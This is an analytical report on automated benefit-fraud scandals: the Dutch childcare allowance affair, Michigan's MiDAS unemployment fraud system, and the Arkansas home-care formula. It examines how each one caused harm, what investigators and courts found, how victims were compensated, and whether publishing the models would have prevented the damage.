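After the Bulgarian fraud, the department checked more applications before paying. It chose them with a risk classification model trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model used several dozen indicators, including Dutch citizenship. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that this use of nationality was improper and discriminatory, and that it had lasted from at least March 2016 to October 2018.

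Officials reviewed the selected applications by hand and could ask for more documents. Frans Weekers, the state secretary for finance (a junior minister), warned parliament that law-abiding people might have to wait longer for their money. A wrongly flagged parent with perfect records might face only that delay, but a parent whose contract lacked a signature could lose a year's allowance.

The training examples may also have been a problem. If officials had marked applications as incorrect because of missing signatures or late payments, the model would have learned to find people who struggle with paperwork, who are not necessarily cheating. The inquiry did not examine this because parliament had excluded risk profiles that used nationality from its remit.

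### Investigations of whole childcare agencies

In the summer of 2013 the tax administration set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF) to pursue "facilitators", people who organised fraud on a large scale. The team investigated childcare agencies, among others. When the team suspected an agency, the Benefits department often stopped the allowances of all the parents who used that agency, sometimes mid-year and without warning, before anyone had looked at their individual cases.

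Officials called this the 80/20 approach, assuming that 80% of the parents in such a group were in the wrong and 20% were not. No data supported those figures. In 2015 the administration's leaders noted that they should involve politicians in the "dilemma" of the innocent 20%. The item stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared.

The best-known investigation, CAF 11, affected several hundred families. The team consulted the fiscal investigation service and the public prosecutor, who concluded there was no evidence of fraud at the agency. The department pursued the parents anyway. In March 2017 its technical coordinator advised managers to compensate them, but the managers declined and did not tell the state secretary, Eric Wiebes. That August the National Ombudsman published a highly critical report on 232 of the families. A month later Wiebes told parliament there was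 no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he later called idiotic.

The social affairs ministry, which was responsible for childcare policy, adopted a similar method. It wanted to close bad childminding agencies, and one way was to stop the allowances of parents whose records contained errors, so that the agencies would run out of money. The project plan called them "parents committing fraud", although it also noted that most agencies had inaccuracies in their contracts or timesheets.

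### A €100 gap and a €10,000 debt

A hypothetical family has childcare costs of €11,000 a year. They receive an allowance of €10,000 and must pay the other €1,000 themselves. When the department checks, the mother can document payments of €10,900. Because she can't prove that she paid the full cost, the all-or-nothing rule treats her as never having been entitled to any allowance, and she must repay the €10,000.

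A proportional rule would reduce the allowance by the same percentage as the shortfall:

$$\text{repayment} = 10{,}000 \times \left(1 - \frac{10{,}900}{11{,}000}\right) \approx 91$$

She would owe about €91. In 2014 tax officials proposed a third method, reclaiming only the unpaid part of the parent's own contribution. That would have cost her €100.

In a very similar real case, one parent's childcare cost €11,891 in 2013, and the payments came to €11,775.56, a difference of €115.44, or just under 1%. The department set the allowance for the whole year at zero. The Council of State overturned that decision in April 2019.

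The department applied the rule to other defects too. If a contract omitted the hourly rate, the number of hours or the duration, the department treated the contract as non-existent and the parent as ineligible. Late payment could have the same effect. In one case the Council of State held that contributions for 2008 and 2009 did not count because the parent had paid them in 2013.

Because poorer parents received larger allowances, they generally got the largest bills.

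The statute did not explicitly require this. In 2009 the department asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set the allowance at zero when a parent had not paid her contribution. The State Advocate replied that the department could reduce the allowance instead, that it should assess each case on its merits, and that the strict approach was "arguable". The department chose the strict approach because it saw these parents as fraudsters.

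### Intent or gross negligence

A parent who could not repay at once could ask for a personal payment plan based on what she could afford. After two years she could stop paying, but the department could deduct the remaining debt from benefits and tax rebates for three more years.

The department refused such a plan if it thought the debt was probably due to intent or gross negligence (*opzet/grove schuld*, which the English version of the inquiry report translates as "malice/gross negligence"). The parent then had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, which for the invented family would be about €417 a month. If they missed payments, the tax administration could seize their car or force the sale of their home. The label could also prevent them from getting debt counselling, and other organisations regarded people with it as fraudsters.

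Between 2012 and 2019 the department applied the label to some 25,000 to 35,000 people, mostly over childcare allowance. A common ground was that a parent had reported late that the childcare had stopped, and often no second official reviewed the decision. The department rejected about two-thirds of requests for personal plans because of the label. When the government later examined a random sample, it found the label unjustified by current standards in 94% of cases. Officials had not properly recorded a reason, had no clear evidence, or had never told the parent why.

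An internal memo from February 2016 proposed labelling everyone who owed more than €3,000 grossly negligent, without verification, to clear 7,000 requests quickly. The inquiry could not establish whether the department did so. If it had, it would automatically have labelled the hypothetical mother grossly negligent over her €100 gap.

### Unexplained decisions and incomplete files

The all-or-nothing rule would have done less damage if parents had been able to find out what was missing and send it in. But the inquiry found that the department did not explain its decisions clearly, took far too long to decide objections, and did not handle them independently of the official who made the original decision. The law required it to give parents a second chance to provide documents, but it did not do so in all cases until 2020.

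The files that officials compiled for court cases could also be incomplete. The inquiry committee found that government bodies had supplied information selectively to achieve a particular legal or political outcome, so courts and parliament received it late, in part or not at all. This secrecy clearly harmed individual parents, because a parent who had a missing receipt could have supplied it if told which one it was.

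### Eight years of rulings for the tax administration

In Australia, most tribunal members who ruled on averaging found against the government, but they did so in private. Dutch courts published their rulings, and the highest court supported the government.

The Benefits department had sought court approval for its strict approach, and the Council of State gave it. In August 2011, in a case about housing benefit, the court ruled that the law gave the department no power to waive or reduce a repayment. It then applied the same reasoning to childcare allowance. Parents argued that full repayment violated the principle of proportionality in general Dutch administrative law, but the court answered that the benefits statute did not allow for weighing interests. Some parents invoked the European protection of property, but in 2014 the court held that an advance payment was not property.

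Its most detailed explanation came in a ruling on 8 June 2016. The department told the judges that it could not take into account the part of the costs a parent had paid. It also opposed any threshold, such as accepting proof of 95% of the costs, because the percentage would be arbitrary and parents might adjust their behaviour to it. (The mother in the invented example had proof of 99%.) The court agreed, and cited this ruling in 46 later ones.

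The judges allowed some exceptions. In March 2017 they ruled that a parent did not have to prove she had paid for the whole year if the department had unlawfully stopped her allowance partway through. They overturned the decision about the €115.44 on the narrow ground that the difference was too small for the department to claim the parent had not paid. Neither exception helped a parent who had missed, say, 10% of her payments.

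On 23 October 2019 the court changed its interpretation of the statute. It ruled that the department could award an allowance for the part of the costs a parent had paid, and that it had to avoid disproportionate results. The relevant text had not required the earlier interpretation. Two weeks before the ruling, two state secretaries had decided in favour of proportional awards, and the new rule took effect on 25 December.

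The inquiry committee described how the department and the courts had reinforced each other. After the first rulings, officials told Weekers that they had no other legal option. The judges had accepted the department's account of what the law required. If they had seen the State Advocate's 2009 advice in 2016, they would have known that the government's own lawyer saw scope for partial awards, though the advice would not have bound them.

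### How many victims came through each route

Nobody knows how many of the 43,753 recognised victims came to the department's attention through the risk model, how many through the CAF team, and how many through ordinary checks. The CAF 11 group had 287 parents when the government compensated them, but that was only one of the CAF investigations. The 25,000 to 35,000 people with the intent or negligence label include recipients of other benefits, and the label describes what happened after a debt arose.

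The compensation scheme cannot easily fill the gap. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 3 July from Sandra Palmen, the state secretary responsible for compensation, lists five criteria for recognising that officials were biased against an individual parent. They include stopping her allowance without an individual assessment, asking for too many documents, and refusing or cutting the allowance over the slightest irregularity. All five concern how officials treated the parent, not why they checked her. A parent can also qualify on several grounds, so the numbers for each ground would add up to more than the number of parents.

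Any claim that the algorithm caused most of the scandal, or hardly any of it, therefore goes beyond the evidence.

### What the investigators blamed

The 2020 inquiry committee blamed the legislature for an inflexible law, the tax administration for applying it to parents en masse, and the administrative courts for upholding it. It also found that ministers had seen repeated warnings as isolated cases. The committee had no mandate to investigate the risk model, so its findings do not imply that the model was unimportant.

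A second, more powerful inquiry looked at anti-fraud policy across social security. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", House of Representatives, 2024), again held all three branches of government responsible. This committee did consider data and risk profiles, and concluded that the government had violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment when it used data to combat fraud. It also criticised MPs and journalists for pushing for tough policies, and blamed the practice of funding checks from the money they recovered. Its recommendations included increasing the data protection authority's budget, giving people a right to personal contact with the government, paying legal aid lawyers more, abolishing the whole benefits system, and moving the court from the Council of State to the ordinary judiciary.

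The data protection authority examined a narrower question, whether the tax administration had processed people's data lawfully, and faulted its use of nationality. Amnesty International criticised the secrecy around the system, but it also put discrimination at the centre of the scandal and called the use of nationality racial profiling.

These conclusions are compatible because the investigators examined different parts of the scandal. A data protection regulator, for instance, has no authority over a repayment rule.

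### Applying the prevention test to the model and to the debts

If the department had published the model's indicators in March 2016, anyone who read the list would have seen that citizenship affected a person's risk score, and could have objected without statistics. Few parents would have read it, but lawyers and journalists might have, and the data protection authority could have investigated years earlier than it did. Removing the indicator would have changed the scores of all applicants. Discrimination in selection therefore passes all four parts of the prevention test, at least for this indicator.

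The list would have been less useful for finding indirect discrimination. If some of the other indicators were closely related to nationality, the model could have continued to select foreign citizens disproportionately after the department removed the nationality indicator. To detect that, an auditor would have needed the scores broken down by nationality, along with the results of the checks.

Model transparency would not have revealed why the debts were so large. The model did not calculate repayments, so its code, indicators and weights contained nothing about the all-or-nothing rule. A fairer model would not have made that rule milder either. Without the citizenship indicator, the department would have checked a different set of parents, and more of those who lost everything would have been Dutch citizens, but it would have had the same savings target and been just as ready to reclaim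 €10,000 because of a problem with €100.

Anyone could read about the repayment rule in the Council of State's rulings. In late 2012, officials warned Weekers about the consequences of full repayment. Victims wrote to the social affairs minister, Lodewijk Asscher, in 2013 and 2014. Wiebes asked questions about the rule and supported a milder one, but he dropped the matter when the two ministries could not agree.

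Ministers seem not to have known how widespread the problem was. The 2020 committee called this a blind spot, since ministers had mostly heard about individual cases. Annual figures on how many allowances the department had set at zero, and how small the underlying shortfalls were, would have shown parliament that the problem was general. Parliament could then have changed the law for everyone. It probably would not have done so in 2013, because most politicians wanted a harder line on fraud and the figures might even have pleased them. A change was more likely by August 2017, when the Ombudsman's report appeared. The government went on treating CAF 11 as an exception for almost two more years, which would have been very hard to do if the totals had been public.

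Institutional transparency might therefore have ended the rule a year or two sooner, but only if parliament had been willing to act. The reversal in 2019 followed persistent questions from MPs and from journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws.

### Compensation and its delays

Once the government had decided to pay, it compensated the first parents quickly. By 24 December 2019 it had compensated 280 of the 287 parents in the CAF 11 group. The government then opened compensation to other parents. It had expected several thousand victims, but almost 70,000 people applied.

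Under the standard formula, a parent receives 25% of the amount she wrongly lost as compensation for material damage, plus €500 for each half-year that the problem lasted. If the invented mother's case took ten years to resolve, she would get €2,500 for material damage and €10,000 for the ten years. Adding the €10,000 she originally lost brings the total to €22,500. This is below the minimum payment of €30,000, so she would receive the minimum, as about 60% of recognised victims did.

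| Compensation scheme, end of 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Parents who applied | 69,577 |
| Recognised as victims | 43,753 |
| Paid at least €30,000 | 43,301 |
| Average award | €40,418 |
| Awards above €90,000 | 1,864 |
| Objections still open | 8,703 |

The scheme has also made many mistakes. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to questions from the House of Representatives, reports that 14,805 parents failed a quick first assessment but then qualified in the full review, about a third of all recognised victims. Courts had ordered the compensation office 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and it had missed the date 14,083 times. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that financial penalties for lateness no longer worked as an incentive. Palmen admitted that the system had been unable to cope with the numbers and had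 not complied with the law.

Parents who lost more than the standard award covers, for instance a house or a business, can claim additional damages. More than 20,000 had applied by June 2026, and the government expects about 26,000 in total. The original committee for these claims would have needed another ten to twenty years to clear its queue, so the government is moving parents to two faster routes. One pays fixed amounts for particular kinds of damage, and an independent foundation runs the other. Parents who want an individual calculation again bear the burden of proof, and have to show that the benefits affair caused each loss and how large it was.

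The government aims to finish financial compensation by the end of 2027. In September 2026 the foundation was settling about 300 claims a month but needed to settle at least 675 to meet that deadline, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). A month later the government was expected to miss the deadline, and Palmen told parliament that each year of delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026). By the end of 2025 the operation had cost about €6.9 billion. Just over €1.7 billion had gone to parents as standard compensation.

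### The dispute over 20,000 recipients

On 15 June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the people the government had compensated were not victims. It relied on internal emails and memos and on seven people closely involved in the assessments. If the figure is right, nearly half of the recognised victims received €30,000 or more by mistake, which comes to at least €600 million.

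According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the government recognised many parents as victims because it believed, allegedly in error, that the tax administration had stopped their allowances without first writing to them. The government counted this as bias because a parent who gets no letter has no chance to respond. But the tax administration had kept records of its letters, and officials warned from the start that it had written to many of these parents. The compensation office did not use the records. The ministry said that the records had been widely assumed to be incomplete, and that it had decided to believe parents who said they had received nothing.

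The government's internal auditors examined the records in Auditdienst Rijk's *Onderzoek database met administratieve vastleggingen van verzonden brieven en ontvangen reacties* (2026). On 6 February, Palmen sent parliament another letter with the same title as the July one (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). She accepted that the information was accurate and complete, and acknowledged that using it earlier might have affected the conversations with parents about whether they were victims.

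The ministry did not explicitly deny the newspaper's findings at first, but in July Palmen called the account incorrect and incomplete. She argued that the records prove only that the tax administration sent a standard letter. They do not reliably show how a parent responded, because some parents replied without the official form or took their papers to a tax office counter, where staff did not always register them properly. The compensation office also never recorded a missing letter as a separate ground for compensation, so Palmen said she could not count the parents who had qualified for that reason alone.

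Palmen's objection has some force. A mother who received a letter, sent in her documents and still lost €10,000 over a €100 gap was a victim of the all-or-nothing rule, whatever the records show about the post. Some of the 20,000 may have qualified on such grounds. However, the auditors' findings and the number of insiders make it likely that the government compensated a large group in error. The size of that group rests on their estimates, and only a full reassessment could test it. Palmen has ruled that out because it would be impractical, cause further delay and put parents through the uncertainty again.

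The recipients will keep the money and can still claim additional damages, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). NRC's sources and documents also indicated that the mistaken awards had slowed help for the real victims. The government now uses the letter records in objections and court cases, and Palmen is considering whether to also use them in later compensation schemes.

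## Michigan's unemployment fraud system: automatic findings of guilt

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find unemployed workers guilty of fraud, add penalties of up to four times the disputed benefits, and collect the money. A worker who did not answer a questionnaire could be recorded as having deliberately committed fraud. When the agency later reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed, it reversed about 70% of its fraud findings.

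### Why Michigan automated fraud findings

The 2008 recession left Michigan owing the federal government almost $4 billion in unemployment insurance costs. According to the news site Bridge Michigan, auditors told the state's unemployment agency that its staff were too hesitant to accuse claimants of fraud, and that this hesitancy may have cost the agency between $158 million and $278 million over three years.

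*Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, from a lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, gives the fullest account of what the agency did next. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, urged the agency to reverse a culture in which staff considered fraud findings too punitive. It also advised having an examiner review each decision the software recommended. But the state's request for bids, which CSG helped prepare, required software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention" and issue a decision when someone had not answered a questionnaire. FAST Enterprises, a software company, built MiDAS, and the agency supplied the rules. The state cut more than 500 of the agency's staff in the year the system started.

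### From a wage mismatch to a seized tax refund

The agency's rules, which it called logic trees, were simple. A case began when an employer's wage report did not match what the claimant had told the agency, or when a former employer objected that the worker had quit. Some mismatches arose only because MiDAS spread quarterly wages evenly over the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt spread annual pay over fortnights. Khadija Cole's file, for example, showed wages of $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks.

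MiDAS then sent claimants a questionnaire. Those who had chosen electronic correspondence had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. The electronic group received a generic email telling them to check their online account, often long after their benefits had ended, when they had little reason to look. Paper forms went to the last address on file.

The program had no way to establish what a claimant had intended. If no answer arrived in time, its logic trees required a finding that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of intentional fraud, even if the claimant also indicated that she had not meant to give false information. One was "I needed the money", which could still trigger an accusation in March 2020, according to Bridge Michigan.

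The software usually made these findings at night. It then billed the claimant for the benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. For the 13 weeks of averaged wages, the agency charged Cole $4,706 in benefits and $18,824 in penalties. A claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that, the agency demanded payment with interest and intercepted tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, it garnished the claimant's wages, taking money directly from their pay.

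Between May 2014 and July 2016, the agency collected $5,983.71 from Kristen Mendyk, who said the notices had gone to her old address. She admitted reporting her wages wrongly but said it was a mistake, which the system's logic trees did not distinguish from a lie.

Other claimants had given the agency the right information, but it had lost the records or could not read them. The Detroit Free Press obtained internal documents and appeal decisions about this problem for an article that Government Technology republished as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, had accurately reported that he quit his job in August 2013, shortly before the agency moved its records into MiDAS. The agency accused him of fraud, but its representative conceded at a hearing in April 2014 that he had committed none. Another man had faxed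 his form to the agency, where it went into a filing system that MiDAS could not read.

### What the notices left out

In the questionnaire, the agency told people that there was "a question of eligibility and/or qualification" about their claim. It warned that if they did not respond, it would decide based on the information available, but not that it would treat their silence as fraud. It also did not explain why it was suspicious. CSG had recommended a title that mentioned fraud, a statement that the employer had supplied evidence, and the amount at stake. The agency instead dropped factual details that its older form had included.

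After a finding, claimants received two notices with the same title and form number. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid them. The other accused them of fraud but said only that their actions "indicate you intentionally misled and/or concealed information".

Michigan's Auditor General examined these letters in an April 2016 audit, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan quotes in its *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The auditor considered most of the agency's form letters clear, but identified a "material condition", the more serious grade of audit finding, in how the agency gathered evidence and explained its decisions. The agency needed to give people "the facts and rationale" behind a suspicion of fraud. The auditor also linked inadequate notice in 2014 to missed appeal deadlines, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated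 Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

### Comparing automatic findings with those that involved staff

The most quoted figure about MiDAS, an error rate of 93%, comes from the agency's first review, in late 2016. That review covered 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged. The agency found no fraud in 20,965 of the reviewed cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state had wrongly accused at least 20,000 people.

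The 93% figure applies only to automatic findings in that first batch. *Automated Stategraft*, an article by Kohl, a law professor who has represented claimants, applies it to all of the more than 60,000 findings, for which it is too high.

In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported that it had reviewed 14,454 of about 28,000 fraud cases in which staff had played some part, and had reversed 6,872, or 47.5% of those reviewed (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). It published the final results that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

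| Fraud findings | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, first review (late 2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Automatic, final result (August 2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some staff involvement, interim result (May 2017) | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Referred to an investigator, final result (August 2017) | 22,589 | 44% |

The number of automatic cases almost doubled between the first review and the final one. The agency did not explain why in its announcement, but it may have moved some cases from one category to the other.

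The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, claimants had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. They might still have had to repay the benefits, but not pay the penalty.

The figures also do not show that human involvement halved the error rate, because nobody assigned cases to investigators at random, and the cases that reached them may have contained stronger evidence of fraud from the start. "Involvement" could also be minimal. In Cole's two cases, an employee opened the file and the software moved it from pending to closed within seconds. The reviewers' decisions are an imperfect measure of error too, because the reviewers worked for the agency that had made the original findings and were applying newer rules under heavy political pressure.

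The comparison shows that employee involvement was a weak safeguard. Examiners used the same logic trees as the software, so they would reach the same result when a claimant had not answered the questionnaire. In the interim review, 72% of the reversals were cases in which the agency had averaged wages over a quarter. Reversals for all other reasons made up about 13% of the cases reviewed. Most of the known errors in this group therefore came from a rule the agency had adopted, and more careful employees following that rule would have made the same errors. A legal right to human intervention would have helped these claimants only if the human could depart from the rule.

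The U.S. Department of Labor had since disallowed averaging, so the agency reversed findings based on it unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not. Some of these reversals may therefore reflect missing evidence, although an agency should have that evidence before it accuses people of fraud.

### Missed deadlines and final decisions

Judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed, according to a February 2016 audit by the Auditor General, reported in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). They reversed, dismissed or modified the others, or sent them back to the agency. Some judges had blamed MiDAS in written decisions as early as April 2014, about 16 months before the agency stopped making automatic findings. In July 2014, one judge attributed a fraud notice to the system's "inability to read fact-finding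 information".

But appeals resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, compared with 62,784 that nobody appealed, so only about 7% of the findings received an independent check. The wait for a hearing was long, and the backlog of appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015.

Once the 30-day appeal deadline passed, the finding became final, and a judge could no longer consider whether it was right. A claimant with good cause could appeal late, but the notices did not mention this. Many people learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund, long after the deadline.

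Michelle Davison's case shows how easily this could happen. In November 2014 the post office returned a notice the agency had sent to her old address. Davison phoned the next month and gave her new address. The agency sent its next fraud finding there, but it never resent the questionnaire she had not answered. She said she received none of this correspondence and found out when the agency intercepted her 2015 tax refund. She filed a late appeal and won in May 2017.

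State officials also cited time limits as a reason not to correct their mistakes. In 2016 the governor's office said state law prevented the agency from reviewing cases more than a year old. Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, replied that the U.S. Department of Labor had told his office the limit did not apply to cases the state had handled in breach of federal rules (Michigan Public, 2016).

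The agency apologised in early 2017 and, after a review, reversed tens of thousands of findings that nobody had appealed. The apology had no legal effect on final decisions, though. Kohl wrote in 2024 that the agency still treated findings as final when claimants had missed the deadline, even if they had never received the notice, and was still garnishing some people's wages. She does not estimate how many people this affected. They presumably include people whose cases the agency did not review, or whose findings it upheld without hearing from them. Mendyk's 2016 redetermination, for example, came back to the agency as undeliverable.

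Winning an appeal did not always end collection either. Administrative judges cleared Felicia Christian, a teaching assistant, after hearings in 2018 and 2019. When she lost another job during the pandemic, the agency began taking nearly $300 from her benefits every two weeks to collect what it claimed was an old debt of almost $2,600, Bridge Michigan reported.

### The lawsuits and what they paid

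*Zynda v. Arwood*, a federal case against agency officials, did more than any other lawsuit to stop the collections. In January 2017 the judge ordered the state to stop collecting from people with fraud findings from the MiDAS period until staff had reviewed each case, according to the Associated Press (2017). In a settlement soon afterwards, the state agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and review the findings. Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies, and later cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100% of the overpayment.

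*Bauserman*, a class action seeking compensation, began in the state courts in 2015 and stalled over whether people could sue the state for money. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, with two exceptions. The vote was 4–3, and the court had never decided the question before, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022).

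The state then settled for $20 million, and a court approved the agreement in January 2024. Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that the class had about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. Carr also cites the common estimate that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people. Most of them therefore got nothing from this settlement, although some had received refunds after the agency's review.

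*Cahoo*, a federal case that began in 2017, went worse for the claimants. Patti Jo Cahoo and four others sued the contractors and a number of officials. In 2021 the trial judge ruled that the questionnaires fell far short of what the constitution required, but could not say whether this had harmed each plaintiff. Someone had opened Cahoo's online account 22 times in the year between her questionnaire and the fraud finding, and she testified that she had probably seen the documents. (The judge dismissed one plaintiff's claims altogether and refused to let the others represent a class.)

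Two years later, a federal appeals court held that the two remaining officials were immune from the suit. The opinion, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), did not decide whether the notices were constitutional. The judges reasoned that the state had sent the four plaintiffs notices and offered them several levels of appeal before it took any money, and that no earlier case had established that such procedures were inadequate. The appeal process had therefore helped protect the officials, even though few people used it in time. The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending, and no settlement in *Cahoo* had compensated the plaintiffs.

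### Whether publishing the rules would have stopped it

Michigan and its contractors were still refusing to disclose the algorithms in 2020. If the agency had published its logic trees in October 2013, any careful reader could have seen that ten days of silence from a claimant led to a finding of deliberate fraud. An employment lawyer would have recognised the problem, because state law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims and determine the facts.

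Model transparency does well on the first two questions of the prevention test here, but the answer to the third is less certain. The U.S. Department of Labor had real power over the agency because it funds the agency on the condition that claimants get a fair hearing. In September 2015, one of its officials told the agency's director that an automated system could not make fraud findings. The director disputed this, although she had already turned the feature off because her staff warned her that it was finding fraud too often. An agency lawyer testified that he had earlier recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that nobody had listened.

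The agency also had a financial reason to continue. Its penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M*, a Michigan business association's account of the review. Even so, disclosing the model at launch would probably have prompted federal objections sooner, perhaps by a year or more, and a change to the logic trees would have protected every later claimant. The case for disclosure is therefore stronger here than for Robodebt, whose method was public for years.

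Individual hearings revealed the lost faxes and unreadable records. Disclosing the logic trees would not have exposed these problems, so regularly publishing appeal results would have been more useful. An explanation also could not have helped a claimant who never saw the questionnaire. For someone who did open it, a sentence naming the employer and the disputed weeks might have been enough to prompt a useful reply, and the trial judge in *Cahoo* thought that adding a basic reason would cost little.

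The agency could have prevented most of the false findings by requiring evidence of intent. Failing to answer a form is not evidence of a lie, so the agency could no longer have automatically found claimants guilty of fraud and penalized them for not responding. Cole would have avoided the $18,824 penalty, although she would still have faced a bill for $4,706 unless the agency also had to prove what she earned each week. Dishonest claimants could then have escaped a penalty by ignoring the agency's letters. The agency could still have recovered documented overpayments from them and investigated those it suspected of lying, but this would have required some of the staff it had lost.

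Better notice would have reduced the number of claimants who did not respond. The agency could have sent letters as well as emails to people who no longer received benefits, looked for a current address when a letter came back, and stated plainly that it suspected fraud. It could also have delayed the finding, and the start of the appeal period, until it had some sign that the person knew about the accusation.

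Reopening cases was the only remedy for people whose appeal deadlines had passed. The agency's review reversed 43,928 findings, almost nine times the number of fraud cases that had gone through appeals, and led to refunds of more than $20.8 million. Because the agency went back to the files itself, the review reached people who had never appealed. If the law had required the agency to reopen every case decided under a rule it had abandoned, the review could have begun in August 2015, more than a year before the public learned of the 93% figure.

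## Home care cuts in Arkansas and Idaho: formulas that had to be opened in court

Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, can pay for home care for disabled people who would qualify to live in an institution. In July 2011 Idaho changed the formula that capped its spending on each person, and in January 2016 Arkansas began using software to set weekly hours of care. Both states cut people's care without properly explaining why. The worst faults became known only after lawsuits gave the claimants' lawyers access to the formulas and the data behind them.

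Of all the benefit scandals, those in Arkansas and Idaho make the strongest case for disclosing the model. But the court orders that protected the most people were based on the states' failure to give proper notice, and Arkansas kept cutting some people's care after it replaced its formula.

### From a nurse's judgement to 23 groups

Bradley Ledgerwood, an alderman in Cash, Arkansas, has cerebral palsy and needs help to eat, dress and change position. His parents look after him. Medicaid used to pay for 56 hours of their care a week, based on a nurse's assessment, according to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020). That was the most his programme allowed.

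Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide to the programme of that name, describes how nurses' role in setting home care hours shrank. Until 2013, a nurse visited the applicant, asked roughly 30 questions and decided the number of hours. The state then introduced a questionnaire with more than 280 questions, but the nurse still decided. From 2016, the nurse asked the same questions and software set the hours by sorting each person into one of 23 "Resource Utilization Groups", each with a fixed allotment.

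A nurse who thought the number was too low could no longer raise it. She also could not easily explain it, because she only collected the answers and the program combined them. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the algorithm's role in the cuts became clear only when Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, began to work out how the program operated. The report also describes how a single point in the scoring could make a large difference. Such jumps are likely when people are sorted into fixed groups, because two people with nearly identical needs can fall on either side of a boundary and receive quite different hours.

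About 4,000 of the 8,000 people in the programme faced cuts, typically of 20% to 50%, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the lawyer who led the challenge. The people who sued in state court said they had lost 43% of their hours on average, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. A cut of that size would reduce eight hours of care a day to about four and a half. As a result of the cuts, people went without food, stayed in soiled clothing and faced a higher risk of falls, according to a summary on the legal research site Midpage (2017).

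Not everyone lost. Ginger Elder, who later sued the state over a different cut, had her hours increased in 2016, 2017 and 2018.

### Diabetes and cerebral palsy

During the litigation, advocates discovered that the software vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy. The mistake reduced care hours for hundreds of people, The Markup (2020) reported.

A patient probably could not have found this error alone. A woman with cerebral palsy could tell that 32 hours were too few, but she could not know whether the state had decided to give people like her less care or the software had mishandled her diagnosis. The nurse who had correctly recorded the diagnosis had no reason to suspect the program. An appeal about her needs would have examined her medical records, which were correct.

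The coding errors affected hundreds of people, but about 4,000 had their hours reduced. Most of them would have lost hours even without the vendor's mistakes, because the state had chosen groups and allotments that gave them fewer hours than the nurses had. Access to the algorithm's logic helped with that problem too, though less directly. Legal Aid held workshops across the state to explain how the algorithm worked, and made videos with its clients about what the cuts had done to them. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, press attention forced the state to correct the errors and led legislators to push for a different system.

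### How Arkansas lost in court and kept the formula

Ledgerwood and another recipient, Ethel Jacobs, first went to federal court. In July 2016 the judge declined to stop the state from using the questionnaire or running the programme, according to an order in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2016). That September the two sides agreed to a protective order that allowed the state to hand over confidential information with restrictions on its use. Jacobs later won her claim that the state had given inadequate notice, and the court issued a permanent injunction, but it rejected her claim that the state lacked ascertainable standards for its decisions. Recipients got better information about their cuts as a result of the case, but the formula stayed in place.

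Seven recipients sued in state court in January 2017, arguing that Arkansas had never told the public about the formula before adopting it. State law requires an agency to announce a new rule so that people can comment, and the published notice had not mentioned the new method of setting hours. In February the judge temporarily barred the state from using the formula to reduce the seven plaintiffs' hours. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November, in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. It also ruled that the plaintiffs did not have to go through the agency's own appeals first, because they were already suffering harm that money could not repair.

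On 14 May 2018 the lower court barred the formula for everyone in the state until the department had adopted it properly. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' own account, *Court Ordered Information*, confirms that the ruling was based on the notice, not on the errors involving diabetes and cerebral palsy.

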